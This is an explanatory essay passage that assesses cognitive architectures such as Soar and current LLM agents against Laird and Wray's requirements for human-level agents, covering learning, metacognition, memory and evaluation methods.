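Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, objects to defining intelligence by a list of functions. His *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines it by a single principle, as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. His *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts both the Newell Test and the 2009 evaluation paper among the approaches that describe intelligence by a set of features, which an evaluator can check one by one. Wang points out that researchers do not agree on the features. They still disagree, since *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) has separate entries for curiosity and causal reasoning, neither of which appears among R0 to R11.

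A list can be improved when people disagree about it, so Wang's more serious complaint is that specifying functions separately changes them. In people, learning is closely connected with perceiving, reasoning and acting. Researchers who study it in isolation usually define it as running an algorithm on data to produce a model. This definition is precise and useful, but it arguably covers only a restricted version of what people do. Other researchers define reasoning or planning on different assumptions, which makes the resulting parts hard to combine.

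This criticism applies less to the 2010 list than to AI textbooks with a chapter on each function. Laird and Wray want one architecture to meet all the requirements together, and they express much the same worry in their warning about extension. Wang counts cognitive architectures among the attempts to put the functions back together. His objection does apply to anyone who scores the requirements separately and adds up the scores.

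Wang would instead measure how fast a system's problem-solving ability changes with experience. If *S*(*t*) is that ability at time *t*, the rate is *S′*(*t*). It is zero for an ordinary program, starts positive and falls to zero for a model that learns during training and then stops, and stays above zero for a system that keeps adapting. This would reveal prior content, because a system that starts with a great deal of knowledge and learns nothing would have a high *S* and an *S′* of zero. But somebody still has to choose the problems, and Wang accepts that any choice introduces bias. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) suggests that a list of competencies may be more practical than a definition, even though no comprehensive list exists.

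### How Laird rated Soar

In 2022 Laird rated Soar on another list, which overlaps with R0 to R11. Nine items come from Newell's 1990 criteria, leaving out those that apply mainly to biological systems, and the rest come from various sources. Newell had himself rated Soar on the items from his list. In Laird's ratings, "yes" means that Soar agents achieve the capability to a significant extent, "partial" that some agents have shown aspects of it, and "no" that none has.

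| Capability | Newell, 1990 | Laird, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible behavior | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive, goal-oriented behavior | Yes | Yes |
| Real-time operation | Yes | Yes |
| Rich, complex, detailed environments | Yes | Yes |
| Symbols and reasoning with them | Yes | Yes |
| Language | No | Partial |
| Learning from environment and experience | Yes | Partial |
| Autonomy within a social community | No | Partial |
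| Self-awareness and sense of self | No | No |
| Modality-specific representations | | Yes |
| Diverse types and levels of knowledge | | Yes |
| Core and commonsense knowledge | | No |
| Reasoning about past and future | | Yes |
| Metacognition | | Partial |
| Emotion | | Partial |

That makes eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no". Laird refers to 16 items but lists only 15, because his numbering follows Newell's and skips number 8.

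Measurements support some of the "yes" ratings. Laird puts the limit for real-time behavior at about 50 milliseconds per decision, and Soar stays within it even with millions of items in its long-term memories. He was stricter than Newell on learning, even though Soar had gained several learning mechanisms since 1990. Developers still have to design an agent with learning in mind, and Soar has no general way to learn perceptual categories or to predict how its surroundings will change. Metacognition is rated "partial" because impasses help an agent reason about its actions, but to reason about its own knowledge, the agent needs additional knowledge that most Soar agents lack.

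Laird explains the "no" for sense of self by saying that a Soar agent can work out what it would do in a given situation but has no explicit representation of itself to reason about. The other "no" covers commonsense knowledge and the basic knowledge that psychologists call core knowledge. Laird leaves open whether nobody has supplied this knowledge or Soar's memories and learning mechanisms cannot handle it. The rating alone therefore doesn't show whether the problem is missing prior content or a defect in the architecture. The 2009 paper had found the same difficulty in interpreting good results.

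### Rosie, and what Laird thinks is missing

Several ratings, including the "partial" for language, rely on Rosie, a Soar agent that learns new tasks from a human teacher. *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents* (2016) describes a version with a robot arm, a camera and foam blocks on a table. Four places on the table stand for a pantry, a stove, a garbage bin and a table. If the stove is on, the simulation marks any block on it as cooked. The teacher types instructions into a chat window and can click on an object in the camera image to point to it.

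The teaching starts with words. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) explains how a Soar agent can learn to connect "red" with a color, "right of" with an alignment of objects, and "move" with picking something up and putting it down. The agent asks about words it doesn't know, so the teacher doesn't have to plan the lessons in a particular order.

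Rosie has since learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, sudoku and river-crossing puzzles. For each, it learns the goal, the legal actions, what counts as failure, and the meaning of any special terms, such as "captured". It has also learned to make deliveries on mobile robots and, in simulation, to patrol a building and raise the alarm if there is a fire. It generalizes from a single lesson and improves with practice. By the standards of the 2009 paper, this is impressive taskability and instructability. But Rosie understands only restricted language, and it starts with procedural and semantic knowledge that its developers provided. Laird says other Soar agents do not learn new tasks from scratch without such knowledge.

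After forty years of working with Soar, Laird still felt that essential elements were missing, although he writes that an optimist would take his ratings to mean that it is well past the halfway point. He offers two explanations for this feeling.

One limit of the ratings is that they record whether a capability exists, not how broad it is. A capability that Soar agents have shown on several tasks may not work on every task a general agent might meet. Laird says a harsher judge would change many of the "yes" ratings to "partial". The examples also come from many separate agents. The simulated pilots of TacAir-Soar flew US tactical air missions with more than 8,000 rules, and other agents have run without interruption for 30 days, but these results don't show that one agent could do both and also learn sudoku from a teacher.

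The other explanation, which Laird feels most strongly about, is that Soar cannot "bootstrap" itself from the architecture and some innate knowledge into an agent that is capable across a wide range of tasks. Even Rosie does not get very far without close human guidance. It cannot form new abstract concepts by itself, or invent new abstract operators, the larger units of action it would need to organize an unfamiliar task. Laird mentions one project that was making progress on the operators, in which an agent uses its episodic memories to learn what actions do and then plans with that knowledge.

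## 2022 to 2026: large language models judged by Laird's criteria

Laird published his ratings of Soar a few months before ChatGPT's release, and his views on LLMs have changed along with the systems. In July 2022, Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird warned in *Thinking About Thinking* that AIs that produce fluent text "can give the false impression of a mind at work". They called these AIs specialized systems that needed massive training to do narrowly defined tasks. They thought even the most versatile AIs of the time could handle only one kind of task, such as games.

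They recommended building on the Common Model of Cognition, their description of the human-like mind based on features that many cognitive architectures share. In this model, learning happens automatically, as a side effect of the system's thinking.

The criticism that large language models are narrow has held up poorly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that reason, write and run code, browse the web and work with other agents. The criticism about learning has held up better, and Laird's group took it up the following year.

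### A transformer inside Soar

By 2023 Laird, Wray and colleagues were impressed by how well LLMs retrieve knowledge that fits a context. But in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, they wrote that LLMs still lacked much of what an agent needs, including perception, decision-making, planning and lasting learning from experience. They proposed giving Soar a new long-term memory built from a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs. The transformer would learn from the agent's own experience instead of from text.

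Whenever perception or a retrieval changed working memory, the transformer would learn to predict the next changes. Its predictions would go into a separate part of working memory, so the agent would not confuse them with things it had seen or remembered. A failed prediction could alert the agent to something unusual. The agent would still need episodic memory to recall exactly what it had promised someone, because the transformer could only predict the sort of promise the agent tends to make.

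Online learning was the main obstacle. Transformers usually train on the same data repeatedly in large batches, but an agent has each experience only once, and new learning might overwrite old. As a fallback, the group imagined a robot that works for eight hours a day and then retrains its transformer by replaying its episodic memories. This is batch learning, which R11 seems to exclude. It would work only because Soar's other memories could retain what the robot learned during the day until the transformer was retrained.

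### Familiar patterns in LLM agents

In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025) examined agents made mostly of LLMs. They identified several solutions that recur in architectures from different research traditions, including separate long-term memories, the division of tasks into subtasks, and a cycle of observing, deciding and acting. ReAct, an early and influential method in which an LLM writes down its thoughts before acting, follows most of this cycle but has no explicit step for committing to one option, such as Soar's selection of an operator.

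Researchers looked most closely at memory in Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a village inhabited by LLM agents. Each agent stores observations and more general reflections, such as that a villager named Klaus is passionate about research. Other researchers often cite these stored memories as episodic memory, although the simulation's developers did not call them that.

Wray and colleagues compared it with nine characteristics of episodic memory, adapted from Nuxoll and Laird's work. Three were clearly present: the memories were about the agent's own experiences, could cover periods of different lengths, and came back spontaneously. Three were partly present, including the use of objects in the scene as cues. Two were missing: agents could not deliberately search their past, and the system divided experience at fixed intervals, such as every 100 observations, instead of where one event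 ended and another began. It was unclear whether the agents could distinguish a memory from their present understanding.

Two other patterns, reconsideration and knowledge compilation, were rare in LLM agents. In reconsideration, an agent checks whether a goal or plan it has committed to still makes sense. LLMs tend to continue in the direction they have started. Knowledge compilation saves the results of costly reasoning for immediate reuse, as chunking does in Soar. Some agents came close to this. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, stores what it works out as small programs. ExpeL writes down general lessons from practice problems, but needs a separate training stage.

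A year later, Fan and Lan's *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) compared ten older architectures with 42 newer systems, one mechanism at a time. Its scale runs from D0, a mere resemblance, to D4, where experience changes how the agent later uses the mechanism. The scale is more informative than Laird's "yes", "partial" and "no" because it distinguishes having a component from using it to control behavior.

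Fan and Lan found that individual systems had made considerable progress on recovering from failure and on learning and compiling skills. But no system had Soar's full sequence, in which a particular kind of impasse opens an isolated workspace and the agent then compiles the solution. Systems also still lacked lasting intentions combined with reconsideration, so the 2025 diagnosis remained partly correct. Fan and Lan graded the most advanced example they found of each mechanism, which may not be typical, and they do not claim that independent graders would agree.

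### Laird's newer requirements

Laird has also continued to derive requirements. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2025), a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, starts from situations in which an autonomous ship cannot obey all its orders. In one, a ship that urgently needs to return to port learns that a sailor has fallen overboard. A policy that weighs the value of a rescue against the value of returning does well overall in 1,000 simulated runs. But in some runs the ship spots the sailor and then turns back to port, violating the norm that rescue becomes a duty once the sailor has been seen. An agent therefore needs preferences that can depend on such details.

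Jones and colleagues derive seven types of necessary knowledge from scenarios like this. As in 2010, they reason from the demands of an environment to what an agent must have, and claim that these types are necessary but not sufficient. But these requirements concern knowledge, which could be in Soar's rules or in an LLM's weights, so they do not favor any architecture.

Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, stay closer to the 2010 list. They ask how an agent can cope with events its designers never considered, such as a lane-following system's first encounter with snow. The agent must usually survive the first encounter, react as quickly as the situation demands, and improve after a few more. They argue that broad prior knowledge is not a complete solution, because nobody can assume it covers everything in an open world.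 Their argument is about learned policies in general, but it also applies to LLMs, however much text they have learned from.

### R0 to R11 applied to current systems

This table applies the 2010 requirements to the LLMs and agents of late 2026. The verdicts are not Laird's or Wray's. "LLM agent" here means a general-purpose agent with tools and external memory.

| Requirement | LLM alone | LLM agent | Main reason |
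| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0: fixed structure | Met | Met | The same network and loop serve every task |
| R1: symbol system | Disputed | Met | An agent can write, store and run programs, but it is unclear whether the network itself contains symbols |
| R2: modality-specific knowledge | Partly met | Partly met | Many models process images and sound, but they have no dedicated spatial workspace like Soar's |
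| R3, R4: large, diverse knowledge, general and specific | Met | Met | Training covers a vast range of subjects |
| R5: much or little knowledge of the task | Partly met | Partly met | Systems can reason, search or ask, but they can also make up answers |
| R6: beliefs about what is not perceived | Partly met | Met | The context window is limited, and an external memory extends it |
| R7: hierarchical control | Partly met | Met | Agents divide long tasks into subtasks, though they are weaker at reconsidering plans |
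| R8: metacognition | Partly met | Partly met | Models differ greatly in how well they recognize ignorance |
| R9: range of deliberation | Partly met | Partly met | Long deliberation works better than fast reaction |
| R10, R11: diverse and online learning | Not met | Disputed | The weights stay fixed, so the answer depends on whether saved notes count |

R1 is easier to judge for agents than for models. An agent with a file system and a code interpreter has all four of Newell's functions because it can edit stored files piece by piece, access them by name, compose new programs and run them. The interpreter is outside the neural network, but Newell's definition does not require all the functions to be in one component.

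### Knowledge and its limits

LLMs go far beyond what Soar agents have shown on R3. They have absorbed much of the commonsense knowledge that Soar lacked, a gap that led to one of its two "no" ratings. R8 covers whether LLMs can detect the limits of their knowledge.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures part of this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it either answered wrongly or declined to answer. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, a rate of 50% means that it gave 20 wrong answers and declined to answer the other 20.

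A low rate does not by itself show self-knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In their 2023 proposal, Laird and colleagues called made-up answers a significant challenge for using LLMs in autonomous agents. One remedy is to have the model evaluate its own answer, but Wray and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on LLM agents that this evaluation can be as unreliable as the answer.

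R8 also covers knowledge of one's own ways of thinking. Jones and colleagues expect this to matter when an agent meets a conflict nobody foresaw, because the agent may have to reconsider what kind of problem it faces before trying to solve it. A test of factual questions does not measure this knowledge.

### Long tasks and quick reactions

For R9, the best evidence about extended work comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon of the leading public models grew from about an hour in early 2025 to several hours by the end of that year. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

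These results suggest that LLM agents can sustain long deliberation, but R9 also requires them to act immediately when necessary. Soar keeps each decision below about 50 milliseconds. Models that reason at length before answering need much more computation, which is a problem when they must act quickly.

R9 also requires the agent to judge how much thought a situation deserves. Fan and Lan found agents that ask for help when they are uncertain, but none that also use uncertainty to allocate resources, interrupt their work and decide when to stop. Laird's group has suggested borrowing from human emotion, which rests on appraisals of how new and urgent a situation is and how much control a person has over it. These appraisals help people decide whether to plan or run away.

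A long task is also very different from the long-term existence that C8 describes. An agent could complete a task of many hours and retain nothing from it for the next one.

### Do saved notes count as learning?

The 2023 proposal distinguishes two ways an LLM can adapt without changing its weights. An LLM often picks up a pattern from examples in its context window, which researchers call in-context learning. Laird's group found the name odd because the adaptation is temporary. But they accepted that the external memory in Generative Agents provides persistent learning, because it changes later behavior.

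For their top grade, Fan and Lan require more than saving text. Experience must also change how the agent will select or control its actions in future. They say that AgeMem, a memory system for LLM agents, qualifies. Rosenbloom and colleagues describe human-like learning as automatic, and an agent that decides what to write down does not meet that description because it is learning deliberately. Soar would not fully meet it either, because its agents must deliberately store new facts in semantic memory.

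The example of Joe the pitcher shows why Laird's distinction is reasonable. If Joe saves a note about left-handed batters and never sees it again, he has learned nothing useful. But if the software retrieves the note at the right moment and he throws the curve, experience has changed his behavior while he was still playing, as R11 requires. An experimenter could test this by running the same agent through later games with its memory on and off.

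Notes are less adequate for R10, which covers every kind of knowledge an agent uses. They can hold facts, past events and written procedures, and stored programs can hold some skills. But if Joe gets better at reading a batter's stance, he may not be able to say what he learned, and an LLM agent would probably need new weights to retain that kind of improvement. A growing collection of notes also becomes harder to search. Researchers on Soar and ACT-R had the same problem with compiled knowledge, because finding a saved result can take more computation than working it out again.

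Agents with a working memory system therefore meet R11 at least in part, and R10 to a lesser extent.

### The 2009 criteria and today's tests

Taskability and instructability have improved greatly since 2009. A person can now describe a new task in ordinary language, correct the agent as it works, and give it documents to learn from. Rosie also learned from instruction, but only in restricted language.

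Prior content has become much harder to control. In AMBR, investigators could at least ask a team which rules and strategies it had built into its model. An LLM's training data are too large to inspect in full, and developers often do not disclose them. If the data contain a test's questions or similar ones, a good score may reflect memory more than general ability. Even when the questions are new, the model may have seen similar ones in training.

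This also weakens incrementality as a measure. An LLM may need just one sentence of instruction for a new task, but only because its training has already supplied most of the relevant knowledge. Researchers would have to train different network designs on the same data to find out what the design contributes.

The software around a model is easier to compare. Two agents that use the same LLM start with the same trained knowledge, so if their instructions are also equivalent, a difference in performance points to their memories, tools or control loops.

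### Do LLMs refute the requirements?

LLMs are not human-level across the full range that the 2009 paper had in mind, so they cannot be the single counterexample that would refute one of Laird and Wray's requirements. But their success already weakens the case for some of the requirements. Models whose weights never change during use can do work that takes a skilled person several hours, so much intelligent behavior does not depend on online learning in the network. R1, the requirement for a symbol system, has also lost some support. The main reason for thinking that an architecture needed a symbol system was to let it follow new instructions made of familiar parts, and LLMs can do this even though nobody built a symbol system into them.

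One can also argue that the working system is the agent, not the model. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness (the surrounding software). If the harness supplies memory and online learning, those requirements may still be necessary, with the architecture spread across the LLM and the harness. Fan and Lan report that many modern agents arrived at old mechanisms independently, with no documented borrowing. That is some evidence that the mechanisms meet real needs, though they could be useful without being necessary.

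Removing components would help decide between these interpretations. If an agent without lasting memory could do a varied job for a year as well as one that had it, that would be strong evidence against R11. Tasks of a few hours are too short to settle this. For now, the second interpretation seems more plausible for R11, while R1 looks weaker as a requirement on what designers must build in.

Crediting the harness also requires evidence that its components do what their names suggest. In *The Testability Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of 59 popular Python projects on GitHub that are self-described cognitive architectures. In 22% of the projects, the documentation mentioned no code files, so there was nothing to check. In another 36%, every file mentioned existed. The remaining 42% mentioned at least one missing file, and in half of these projects, about 8%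 or more of the files mentioned were missing. Outdated documentation explains little of this, because 85.5% of the missing files had never appeared in the projects' visible histories.

Chen and colleagues had wrongly predicted that such gaps would be nearly universal. Their sample includes only projects that call themselves cognitive architectures, so it is weak evidence about the leading AI companies' agents. And because they checked only whether files existed, even a project with perfect documentation might contain a "memory" or "metacognition" module that does nothing useful. An earlier, deeper audit of two systems found that in one of them, 18 of 25 named modules produced values that never reached an output.
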